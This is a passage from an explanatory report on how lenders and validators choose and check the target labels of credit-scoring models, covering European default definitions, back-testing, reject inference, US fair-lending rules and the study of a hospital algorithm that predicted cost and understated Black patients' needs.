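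The rules for leaving default are also easy to get wrong. If a new sign of default appears during the probation period, the period restarts. Other borrowers can leave default with small arrears, but a borrower with a restructured loan can't leave while any amount is overdue, and must also have made a "material payment" during probation. Banks may define "material payment" themselves, and the ECB expects them to monitor whether their definition works.

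Banks with few defaults of their own sometimes use outside data, which may define default differently. The ECB wants the bank to understand the outside definition fully, adjust for any difference that matters, and preferably add a safety margin to its estimates. British rules are similar. According to Better Regulation's *Application of the definition of default in external data*, firms must verify, among other things, that the external data use the same day count and materiality thresholds as their own.

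A bank needs approval before it changes its definition of default. It must then show that its model still separates good borrowers from bad ones under the new definition. If it doesn't, the ECB says the bank must redevelop the model, not just recalibrate it. Recalibration raises or lowers the predicted probabilities but normally leaves borrowers in the same order, so it can't help if the new definition has changed who is risky.

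Validators also have to keep up with rule changes. The June guide still gives the old 30-day limit for late invoices in factoring, but the EBA has since replaced it, so for a while the correct label for a late invoice will depend on the date.

### The EBA's handbook for validators

The EBA has also written a handbook on validation. The final version, published in August 2023, was meant to make supervisors' expectations more consistent, according to Bandini, Cortesi and colleagues (2025) in *EBA Supervisory Handbook on the Validation of Rating Systems*. The EBA (2022) explained when it consulted on the draft that the handbook is addressed to supervisors, who may depart from it when their own judgement requires.

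The EBA's draft *Supervisory handbook on the validation of rating systems* (2022) gives validators two main jobs: challenging the main methodological choices of the unit that built the model, and regularly measuring the model's performance. The first job could include questions about the target. For the second, validators are to use "the regulatory definitions of the realised default rate" when they test whether the model separates risky borrowers from safe ones and whether the predicted default rate in each risk grade matches the realised one.

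The EBA says validators should analyse nearly everything independently the first time they validate a model. In later years, they can rely largely on their earlier conclusions for some parts that have not changed. This saves repeated work, but a default definition can become unsuitable even if nobody edits it. For example, if a bank starts offering payment holidays in a model's third year, fewer struggling borrowers will reach 90 days late.

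### Reviewing a definition step by step

None of these documents gives a complete procedure for reviewing a target, but a validator can build a reasonable one from their requirements and the methods scorecard developers already use. Suppose the invented lender from earlier, which has 10,000 accounts, labels the 400 that reached 60 days late as bad and uses the resulting model to decide whom to refuse.

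The validator begins by recomputing the labels. She takes the raw records of what each borrower owed and paid, writes her own code from the written definition, and compares her labels with the lender's. Suppose she finds 406 bad accounts and the lender has 400, with 388 on both lists. The totals are close, but 30 accounts have different labels: 18 are bad only on her list and 12 only on the lender's. She reads those 30 files. Some of the differences will come from mistakes in her own code. If most of the 18 came from a loan book that the lender bought from a competitor, the competitor's system may have counted missed payments instead of days past due.

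The validator also checks the accounts that the lender excluded because of "technical" errors, since such exclusions are an easy way to lower the default count. The ECB accepts the label when a bank approved a payment holiday in time but recorded it late. It doesn't accept it for errors in the borrower's own systems, and it warns against treating payment disputes in general as technical, because that would inflate the number of technical cases.

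Next, she checks whether the label suits how the bank uses the model. She asks the lending managers what they do with the score and what would make them regret a decision. If they use it to refuse five-year loans, for example, a label based on the first 24 months leaves out the last three years. For banks that model their own capital requirements, the ECB refers to a "use test" that links those models to creditworthiness assessments, so a label designed to make capital comparable between banks can also affect who gets a loan.

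Then she refits the model with other cut-offs and windows and tests each version against every label. The invented figures below are each model's scores on accounts she kept out of training, using the standard ranking measure, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Label used in training | Tested on 60 days late | Tested on 90 days late | Tested on write-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days late | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
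| 90 days late | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Write-offs | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Each model does best on its own label, as expected, so the validator learns more by checking which applicants only one model would accept. Suppose the 60-day and 90-day models would each accept 9,000 of the lender's next 10,000 applicants, with 8,700 accepted by both. Each model would then refuse 300 applicants whom the other would accept. If seasonal workers are 5% of all applicants but 40% of those refused only by the 60-day model, the validator has found a group whose access to credit depends on the cut-off. She still doesn't know which cut-off is right. If the choice had changed the decision for hardly any applicants, though, she could have moved on to other checks.

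She also looks at the cures, the borrowers who went bad and then recovered. The lender never wrote off 220 of the 400 bad accounts. She checks how those borrowers recovered, because catching up from wages is different from having the debt rolled into a new loan. If 160 of the 220 repaid all their arrears from their own income within six months, then 40% of the lender's examples of bad borrowers are people who had a temporary problem and solved it.

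The indeterminate accounts need a similar check. In this sample, the developers left out 600 borrowers who were 30 to 59 days late at their worst. Without them, the developers report a ranking measure of 0.80. When the validator puts the 600 back and counts them as not bad, the measure falls to the 0.76 in the table, which is closer to what the lender should expect in practice.

She also checks whether the definition changed within the sample. She plots the share of accounts that turn bad each month and looks for jumps that coincide with a new computer system, a merger or a new rule. The OCC's 1997 guidance is no longer in effect, but its suggestion to keep a "portfolio chronology log" of events that affected lending is still useful for this.

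If the definition did change, the best remedy is to relabel every old account. When records are missing for some years, the ECB lets a bank correct the totals for those years instead, if it has relabelled at least two years of data account by account. Suppose the default rate in those two years was 2.0% under the old definition and 2.4% under the new one. The bank might multiply its older rates by 1.2, which would raise a default rate of 3.5% in a past recession to 4.2%. The corrected rate could easily be too low. If the new definition mainly adds restructured loans, and banks restructure many more loans in a recession, a ratio from two calm years will miss much of the difference. The ECB requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty.

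Finally, the validator writes a finding. The EBA's draft calls for a clear opinion on the model's performance and, as good practice, an account of earlier deficiencies, how severe they were and what the bank did about them. A good finding would report that 160 of the 400 borrowers labelled bad had caught up within six months, that the choice of cut-off decides the outcome for 600 of 10,000 applicants, and that seasonal workers bear much of the harm. The validator would then ask the developers to rebuild the model with a later cut-off, or to show by a given date why 60 days is right for refusing loans. A vaguer finding, such as "The definition of bad may not fully capture creditworthiness", would let the developers agree and change nothing.

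### Why back-testing can't find a wrong label

Most of that work falls outside the test that validators rely on most, which is back-testing, or comparing a model's past predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank puts 1,000 borrowers in a grade with a PD of 4%. It expects 40 defaults. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 6.2,$$

so a validator using the usual 95% range would accept anything from 28 to 52.

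Suppose two banks each have such a grade and each record exactly 40 defaults. At one bank, 36 of the 40 borrowers never repay. At the other, 10 never repay, and the other 30 are seasonal workers who catch up by the summer. Both models pass with a perfect result, even though the second bank is refusing credit mainly to people who would have repaid.

The reason is quite general. Let $s_i$ be the score of borrower $i$, $Y_i$ the label, and $Y_i^*$ what the lender really wants to know, such as whether the borrower eventually repays. Every back-test is a calculation of the form

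$$T = f\big((s_1, Y_1), (s_2, Y_2), \ldots, (s_n, Y_n)\big).$$

The calculation does not use $Y_i^*$, so two banks with the same scores and labels will get the same result, however different their borrowers are. This applies to measures of ranking, comparisons of predicted and realised default rates, and tests on later years.

Back-testing finds errors in predicting the label. In a 1997 OCC example, a scorecard had 60 good accounts for every bad one at a score of 200, and later only 30. The ranking of borrowers was unchanged, so the model was still a valid predictor of risk by the OCC's standard, but the bad rate at that score had roughly doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%. Comparing expected and actual rates reveals this change, but it would not reveal that the lender had been counting the wrong accounts as bad from the beginning.

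Relying on back-tests can make the target harder to improve. In the table above, the model trained on write-offs scores 0.69 against the 60-day label, while the existing model scores 0.76. A committee that compares candidates on that label will keep the existing model, even if write-offs are much closer to what the lender cares about.

A validator can find outside evidence in later repayments, collection records or a conversation with someone who knows the borrowers. Inspecting the model may suggest where to look. For instance, if seasonal work sharply lowers an applicant's score, she can check whether seasonal workers fail to repay or just repay late. Measurement theory, covered in a later section, provides more formal tests of whether a proxy is any good.

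### Does the new American guidance ask for more?

A defender of SR 26-2 could reply that it already covers this problem. The agencies define outcomes analysis as a comparison of outputs with "corresponding real-world outcomes" to assess performance "relative to model objectives and business use". They don't mention the training label. If the business uses a score to refuse loans, the relevant outcome is arguably whether borrowers repay, and a validator who tests only 60-day lateness has not completed the outcomes analysis.

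How far a validator can question a default definition depends on how the bank states its objective. If the objective is "to rank applicants by their chance of falling 60 days behind within 24 months", the label meets it by definition, and the validator needs only the usual back-test. If it is "to identify applicants who can repay a car loan", the validator can ask for evidence that the label is a good measure of that. The people who write the statement of purpose are often the people who chose the label, so it is useful for the validator to send back any statement that names the label instead of the lending decision.

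The word "corresponding" can also be read more narrowly, so that the outcome corresponding to a predicted default is just a default. The agencies give no example to show which reading they intend, and they have little reason to clarify it later because they won't criticise a bank for non-compliance. The guidance gives validators good grounds for testing the target against something else, but doesn't require them to do so.

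### What a validator can't challenge

Validators of European capital models have less freedom. They can't replace 90 days with 120 or drop the 1% limit on restructuring losses, even if they agree with the critics who told the EBA that the limit classifies people who will repay as in default. They can report that the bank has misapplied the definition, but they can't report the definition itself as a defect in the model, because the law requires the bank to use it.

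Banks have some room to change the default definition, but nearly all the permitted changes count more borrowers as defaulted or count them for longer. A bank may add signs of unlikeliness to pay, use a lower materiality threshold as one of those signs, or lengthen the probation period. A validator who thinks the bank recognises defaults too late can therefore recommend a change to the bank, subject to the ECB's approval. If the validator thinks the definition labels too many people as defaulted, the regulator would usually have to change the rules.

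The argument for this restriction is that it keeps banks' capital comparable and stops them from hiding losses. The same label may still be unsuitable for deciding who gets a loan, and a validator can raise that question wherever the bank uses the model for lending. She could recommend a separate scorecard with its own target, although the use test limits how far a bank can separate its lending decisions from the ratings it uses to calculate capital.

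## When have credit labels measured the wrong thing?

A lender can get a bad label if it tracks borrowers for too short a time, relies on records that a government policy has changed, or learns only from the applicants it accepted. Economists have studied all three problems in real lending data, and a back-test against the recorded label would have missed them.

### A lender that judged its loans too early

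Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a British company that lends to people with poor credit. The average first loan was about £290, lasted five and a half months and had an annual interest rate of 663%. After a month, borrowers in good standing could top up the loan to its original amount, and the lender's profits came largely from these top-ups over the next year or two. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

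The lender's loan examiners decided which new applicants to accept but had no control over the loan amount or interest rate. They earned a salary plus a bonus that rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The lender used such a short window because about 62% of examiners left within six months, and a bonus based on profits two years later would have meant little to most of them.

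The researchers wanted to know whether examiners held some groups to a higher standard. They couldn't tell from average profits, because one group may contain more very safe borrowers even if everyone faces the same standard. The useful comparison is between each group's marginal applicants, whom a lenient examiner would accept and a strict one would refuse. If marginal immigrants bring in more profit than marginal native-born applicants, the lender is refusing immigrants who would be at least as profitable as some of the native-born people it accepts.

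Dobbie and colleagues could estimate these profits because the branches assigned new applicants to examiners by rota. Immigrants went to an examiner from the same background, but within each group the strict and lenient examiners saw similar people. In an invented example, a strict examiner lends to 60% of applicants and a lenient one to 70%. The lender earns an average of £170 per applicant from the first and £203 from the second, counting people who don't borrow as zero. The extra borrowers must account for the difference, so their average profit is

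$$\frac{203 - 170}{0.70 - 0.60} = £330.$$

The researchers applied a more elaborate version of this calculation to 45,507 first-time applicants and 254 examiners. Marginal native-born applicants brought in £197 each, and marginal immigrants £570 more. Marginal older applicants brought in £348 more than younger ones. Men and women were about equally profitable. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply a 95% range of roughly £230 to £910 for the immigrant gap and £30 to £670 for the age gap. But comparing average borrowers rather than marginal ones would have put the immigrant gap at only £102.

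The researchers blame the bonus. In their model, an examiner approves a loan if her expected bonus covers what approving it costs her, $t$. Let $\pi$ be the long-run profit she expects, $b$ the bonus rate, and $\beta_g$ the amount of short-run success that comes with each pound of long-run profit in group $g$. She approves the loan if

$$b\,\beta_g\,\pi \ge t, \quad \text{or} \quad \pi \ge \frac{t}{b\,\beta_g}.$$

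If $\beta_g$ is half as large for immigrants, an unprejudiced examiner will demand twice as much profit from them. This could happen if immigrants have less savings and so miss more early payments, but are still good customers over two years. The researchers suspect this is the case, but they had no data on income and spending over time to test it.

They found that, at the same predicted risk of default on the first loan, predicted profits were £38 higher for immigrants and £24 higher for older applicants. Examiners were good at what the bonus rewarded. The second most lenient fifth of examiners refused 8.5 percentage points more of their applicants than the most lenient fifth, which cut the default rate by 2.3 points. Refusing the same number at random would have cut it by about 0.2 points. But the extra refusals also reduced profit by £29 per applicant, a worse result than random refusals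 would have produced.

Another piece of their evidence is weaker. They found no significant difference between groups in the default rate of marginal applicants, and concluded that examiners were unbiased when judged by default, the measure that determined examiners' pay. But marginal older applicants were 14 percentage points less likely to default than younger ones, with a margin of error of about 20 points, so examiners may have been harsher on older people even by that measure. Simple prejudice still seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since immigrants usually met examiners from their own background and the examiners tended to be older themselves.

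Dobbie and colleagues estimate that a machine-learning rule trained on long-run profit would have earned the lender £163 (61%) more per applicant at the margin and £55 (21%) more across all applicants. They found no sign that its predictions were biased by nationality, age or sex. The size of the gain is uncertain because they had to guess how much profit people who never borrowed would have brought in. They assumed that the algorithm predicts those profits perfectly and that examiners knew nothing relevant missing from the data. Their measure of profit also leaves out the cost of running the loans.

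Marginal applicants defaulted on 45% of their first loans but still brought in an average of £334 each. A validator who checked only first-loan defaults would have concluded that strict examiners were doing a good job. A model trained to predict those defaults would have had the same fault as the examiners' bonus and applied it more consistently.

### Late payments that never reached the records

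From the start of the pandemic until September 2023, the US government let people with federal student loans stop paying and charged them no interest. For a year after payments resumed, a period known as the on-ramp, missed payments were not reported to the credit bureaus, the companies that keep people's credit records. Missed payments began to appear on credit reports in early 2025, according to *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog.

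During the pause, no payment was due, so recording a loan as current was accurate but didn't show that the borrower could have paid. During the on-ramp, payments were due and many borrowers missed them, so records that still listed their loans as current were wrong. In Liberty Street Economics' *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), New York Fed researchers combined government data with credit files and estimated that 15.6% of student debt was more than 30 days late at the end of the on-ramp, slightly more than before the pandemic. Credit reports showed less than 1% as seriously late.

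Economists at the Federal Reserve (2021) noted that other borrowers in forbearance also counted as current, even if they were making no payments. European regulators would often count such borrowers as in default. Under the formula in the EBA's guidelines, a 43-month pause without interest reduces the value of a 5% loan by about 16%, far above the 1% limit.

Credit scores rose because late loans were marked as current. Liberty Street Economics reported that the median score of people who had been late on a student loan in 2019, but had not defaulted, rose from 501 to 575 in a year. A later programme also marked defaulted student loans as current, and the median score of borrowers who had defaulted rose from 564 to 608. An earlier post on the same site reported that mortgage borrowers who took forbearance gained 14 points on average, compared with 7 for those who never took it. Forbearance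 borrowers with scores below 620 gained an average of 57 points.

The correction came in the first quarter of 2025, when the share of student debt recorded as at least 90 days late jumped to nearly 8%. More than 2.2 million newly late borrowers lost over 100 points from their credit scores, and those who had started above 720 lost 177 on average. The share has since risen to 10.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026), and to 10.9% in the third, according to *New York Fed* (Farrington, 2026), an article on the bank's November figures.

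A model trained on those years would have predicted that student loans almost never go bad. Worse, it would have failed to distinguish risky borrowers from safe ones. Imagine 1,000 people with student loans, of whom 200 had been late before the pandemic. In normal times, 40% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800 would fall 90 days behind within two years, or 120 people in all. If the records show no late payments for anyone, the model will give no weight to earlier lateness.

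Tests on later months with the same defect would confirm this. Once reporting resumed, the lender would notice that 12% of borrowers were going bad. If the lender only recalibrated the model, the model would predict 12% for everyone, which is far too low for the 200 and more than twice the true rate for the 800. The lender would have to retrain the model on new labels.

Even the first labels after the change can mislead. By the New York Fed's measure, the rate at which student debt became seriously late rose from 0.70% at the end of 2024 to 16.19% a year later, then fell to 7.83% by the second quarter of 2026. The 2025 figure probably includes many people who had stopped paying long before, so a model trained on that year alone would overestimate how often borrowers newly fall behind.

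Using labels from before the pandemic would not solve the problem either. About 3.6 million people defaulted on federal student loans in the six months to March 2026, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Only about a quarter of them had been late or in default in 2019, and nearly half had not yet borrowed or had no payment due that year. Earlier lateness was still informative, since only about 14% of all student borrowers were seriously late or in default in early 2020, but it would have missed most of the people who later defaulted.

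Lenders seem to have been cautious at first, which may have limited the damage from the inflated scores. *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021), a note published by the Federal Reserve, attributes the faster fall in the share of low scores largely to forbearance. It adds that lenders didn't make credit substantially more available to the people who benefited. Borrowers whose scores had risen most were succeeding less often when they applied for new credit. Lenders may have distrusted the scores, or they may just have been worried about the recession.

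Some evidence suggests that repayment problems followed. Cards and personal loans opened in mid-2021 performed as if the borrowers' scores had been 25 points lower, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported in Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*. The St. Louis Fed's *The Role of Credit Scores* (2023) found high card delinquency among people whose scores had recently improved, and called this "suggestive evidence" that they differed financially from people whose scores had improved in earlier years. But forbearance was not the only reason scores rose. *The Role of Credit Scores* notes that people also spent less during lockdowns and received large government payments, so many really were paying their debts on time. A model trained on that period would have had correct labels for these people but still have overestimated how reliably they would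 pay once the help ended.

Gaps in reporting have continued after the pandemic. The share of Americans with a debt in collections has fallen from roughly 30% just before it to about 24%, but an Urban Institute researcher attributes part of the improvement to reporting delays, according to Bloomberg's *US Household Delinquencies Rise Slightly, NY Fed Report Shows*. A validator can guard against such gaps by asking whether every missed payment during the training period could have reached the lender's records.

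### People the lender refused

Every label discussed so far belongs to someone who got a loan. Refused applicants have no repayment record with the lender, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. A model trained only on accepted borrowers may be badly wrong about new applicants, because they include the kinds of people the lender used to refuse.

Lenders often respond with reject inference, which means estimating how the refused applicants would have repaid. In its simplest form, the analysts assume that a refused applicant would have gone bad at the same rate as an accepted one with the same recorded facts $X$:

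$$P(\text{bad} \mid X, \text{refused}) = P(\text{bad} \mid X, \text{accepted}).$$

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants, accepts 700 and refuses 300. To keep the example small, $X$ records only whether each applicant's income is steady or irregular.

| | Accepted | Went bad | Refused | Inferred bad among refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 500 | 10 (2%) | 50 | 1 |
| Irregular income | 200 | 20 (10%) | 250 | 25 |
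| Total | 700 | 30 | 300 | 26 |

The lender adds 26 bad and 274 good cases to its training data and concludes that 5.6% of all applicants would go bad. If its loan officers also read bank statements, which never entered the database, and refused the people whose finances looked most stretched, then 6% of the refused applicants with steady incomes and 30% of those with irregular incomes might have gone bad, for 78 bad cases in all. If instead the officers disliked people with irregular incomes and refused many who would have repaid, the true number might be 11.

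The 700 accepted accounts are identical in all three cases, so the lender cannot use any test on them to determine whether the number is 11, 26 or 78. Without the assumption, it knows only that between none and all of the 300 would have gone bad, so the rate for all applicants is between 3% and 33%.

The assumption is reasonable if the lender made its old decisions using only the facts in $X$. But if it applied a strict cut-off to those facts, it accepted nobody below the cut-off, so the model has no similar borrowers to learn from and must extrapolate. If officers could make exceptions, the data will include some similar borrowers, but the officers probably chose them for reasons that aren't in the database. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper on automated trading, cites a 2004 study by Crook and Banasik that tested this kind of assumption and found that it held only under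 narrow conditions. Traders have an easier time because they can look up what the market did after they declined a trade, whereas a lender has no payment record for a loan it never made.

Newer methods are more careful about which refused applicants to label. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) labels only those whose outcomes a model predicts most confidently, and adds more bad cases than good ones. It uses a fairly simple model for labelling and a different kind for the final scorecard, which reduces the risk that the models will reinforce each other's mistakes. These precautions are sensible, but the labelling model is also first trained on accepted borrowers, so its confidence is not evidence about people whom officers refused for reasons missing from the file.

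Better evidence comes from people who got a loan partly by luck. In the British study, applicants refused by a strict examiner had no loan outcomes, but the researchers could see how loans turned out for similar applicants who happened to get a lenient examiner. This method still gives no information about applicants whom every examiner would refuse.

A lender can also get this evidence without relying on luck, by accepting some refused applicants at random. If the lender in the example accepted 60 of its 300, it should expect about 5 to go bad if the inference is right, about 16 if the officers were good judges, and about 2 if they were prejudiced. The difference between 5 and 16 is large enough to notice, but 2 would be hard to tell from 5 without a larger sample. The lender would lose money on some of these loans, and it would have to consider whether it is fair to lend to people who may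 not be able to repay. The new labels would also rely on the lender's own definition of a bad loan, so collecting them wouldn't fix a poor definition.

### Default, profit and hardship

The British lender mistakenly rewarded its staff for avoiding default when it wanted profit. Borrowers might reasonably prefer a third measure, such as whether the loan leaves them better or worse off. The three measures can give different results even for a handful of people. The invented figures below are for applicants who each want £300 from a lender like the one in the study.

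| Applicant | Chance of default on first loan | Expected long-run profit | Chance that the loan causes missed rent or bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | £60 | 5% |
| Ben | 40% | £450 | 50% |
| Carl | 70% | −£100 | 30% |

Suppose three people borrow from the same lender. Ana repays her loan and never borrows again. Ben keeps topping up his loan and pays far more in interest than he borrowed. Carl soon stops paying, which costs the lender money but limits his own losses. Ben ranks first on profit, second on avoiding default, and last on avoiding hardship. Predicting any one of these outcomes more accurately would not make the rankings agree more.

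In the British study, Dobbie and colleagues define bias as a difference in profit at the margin, so their finding means that the lender turned away immigrants and older people who would have made it more money. It doesn't show whether those people would have been better off with a loan at 663%. The researchers say that the effects of high-cost credit on borrowers are largely unknown and that their data can't settle the question. More than a quarter of applicants wanted the money for an emergency, so a refusal could also cause hardship.

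*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) also uses profit as its measure, with data on about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender. Loans to men and to Black borrowers yielded lower profits than loans to other groups, which the paper interprets as relatively favourable treatment. That is a fair conclusion about the lender's standards, but it doesn't show that the borrowers did well, since a loan that loses the lender money may also damage the borrower's credit record.

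Lenders routinely record defaults and profits, but not whether borrowers miss rent. A reviewer who wants to measure borrowers' hardship would need to survey them or find data on their other bills. If neither is possible, she can at least ask that the model's statement of purpose specify whether the score is meant to predict the lender's outcome or the borrower's.

### Could American law require a better target?

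The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age, national origin and some other traits. From 1977, its implementing rule, Regulation B, referred to an "effects test", according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the NCLC, a consumer advocacy group. Under this test, also called disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need as well.

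The logic of the test extends to the choice of target, although Regulation B did not single out that choice. The most obvious way to look for an alternative is to change the model's inputs and keep the same label. But if an American lender had behaved like the British one, a plaintiff could have argued that predicting long-run profit instead of early default would serve the business better and exclude fewer older applicants.

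The argument works only when the better target also suits the lender. Using the test to make a lender predict hardship would have been much harder, because the lender would then turn away profitable customers like Ben and could say that the alternative failed to meet its business need.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from Regulation B, its rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), takes effect on 21 July 2026. The agency now holds that the Act's wording "does not authorize disparate-impact liability" (quoted in KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*). It had already stopped using disparate impact in fair-lending supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

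The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation. The rule also leaves other laws in place. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor, warns lenders that they still face such claims under state law, though it has an interest in saying so.

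Regulation B still prohibits intentional discrimination, so a lender may not choose a target in order to exclude a protected group. But on the CFPB's reading, a lender does not violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by failing to look for a fairer and more profitable target, even if one exists.

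## How did an algorithm that predicted cost understate Black patients' needs?

Lenders seldom know whether a loan harmed the borrower, but hospitals keep diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings as well as bills, so a reviewer can compare a model that predicts bills with the patients' actual health. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* for a commercial model widely used at American hospitals. The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score.

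### The programme and the test

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital whose care management programme gave patients dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The hospital automatically flagged patients for enrolment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctors some background information and asked them to consider the programme.

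The model predicted each patient's total medical spending for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Its developers excluded race from the inputs.

The sample covered 2013 to 2015 and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured under contracts that made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care. Outside researchers can rarely study a commercial algorithm closely, but in this case they had its inputs, scores and training label, along with the patients' later bills and medical records.

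They compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores. Let $R$ be the score and $H$ a measure of health in the year the score covers. The score is unbiased by this test if

$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[H \mid R, \text{White}].$$

The researchers then repeated the comparison using cost instead of health. A validator who relied on back-testing would have compared only cost, because cost was the label.

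### Sicker patients with the same score

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Counts of conditions can hide differences in severity, so the researchers also looked at medical measurements. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier studies, not deaths in their own sample, to estimate that these two differences correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%.

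At the same score, Black patients' costs were only 3% to 4% higher than White patients'. At the median score, annual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The model therefore passed a calibration check on cost for both groups.

Another common check, comparing Black patients' share of the sample with their share of those selected, would also have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the people whom the score automatically identified, so a reviewer might have concluded that the model favoured them. But Black patients in the sample averaged 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients, so an allocation by need would have given them an even larger share.

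The programme could have distorted the comparison by improving the health of the people it enrolled. The researchers ran several tests for this and ruled out a large effect.

### Why equally ill patients had lower bills

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

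A rough calculation from the averages shows how this gap affects the score. Black patients had 0.7 more conditions than White patients and cost $902 a year more. If they cost $1,801 less at equal health, the additional 0.7 conditions must account for the sum of the two amounts, so each condition adds about

$$\frac{902 + 1{,}801}{0.7} \approx 3{,}860$$

dollars a year. A cost model gives the same score to people with the same expected cost. On these figures, a Black patient would need about half a condition more than a White patient (1,801 divided by 3,860) to get the same score. The actual gap among the sickest patients was a full condition, so this straight-line estimate is too simple for them, but the direction is the same.

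Even with insurance, poorer patients may have trouble reaching a clinic, leaving work or finding child care, and Black patients in the United States are more likely to be poor. Race can also affect care directly. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. They also cite research on patients' distrust of the health system and on doctors who misjudge Black patients' pain.

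The study can't show how much each of these causes contributed to the $1,801 gap. Some of it might come from White patients who received more treatment than they needed. Cost would still be a poor measure of need in that case, because the overtreated patients' scores would be too high.

### Changing only the label

The researchers then trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method and excluded race, but each had a different target: total cost, avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

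For each model, the researchers took the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk and calculated what share of each outcome those patients accounted for.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
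| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best, but all three predicted the other labels reasonably well. The racial makeup of the group varied far more than accuracy did. The group included almost twice as many Black patients when the model was trained on the condition label as when it was trained on the cost label.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar. That is a little generous for total cost, since switching from the cost label to the condition label cuts the group's share of spending by about a quarter. The group's share of avoidable costs falls only slightly, from 18.7% to 18.2%.

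Compared with the total-cost model, the avoidable-cost model identified patients with more avoidable spending and more chronic illness, and it raised the share of patients who were Black by half. A hospital that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies would therefore have had a reason to stop predicting total cost, even if nobody there had thought about race.

### The 46.5% figure

The study's most widely quoted result is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from training a model on a new label.

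In the simulation, the researchers started with the original scores and the 97th percentile cut-off. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the White patient was healthier. They repeated this until the White and Black patients nearest the cut-off were equally healthy, at which point 46.5% of the selected group was Black.

A hospital could not use this procedure to score patients, because it relies on the conditions patients turned out to have, which a model can only predict, and it uses race to decide who swaps with whom. The result also seems sensitive to the simulation's details. Mullainathan, one of the study's researchers, reports a rise from 17.7% to 36.1% for the same kind of simulation in his slides *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*.

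Later writers have confused the simulation with the label experiment. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, for example, presents the rise to 46.5% as the result of replacing the proxy. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% in the table is the best estimate of a new label's effect at this hospital.

A figure of 200 million people has caused similar confusion. It is an industry estimate of how many Americans this whole class of tools scores for risk each year. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) gives 100 million for the algorithm in the study. Neither figure counts people who enrolled in a programme, although *Introducing the Team Card* describes racial disparities in the "program enrolment of over 200 million individuals annually".

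### How much doctors corrected

Doctors could consider any patient who scored above the 55th percentile, so the score alone did not determine who was enrolled. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of the sample. Obermeyer and colleagues compared these patients with the ones other rules would have chosen to fill the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
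|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

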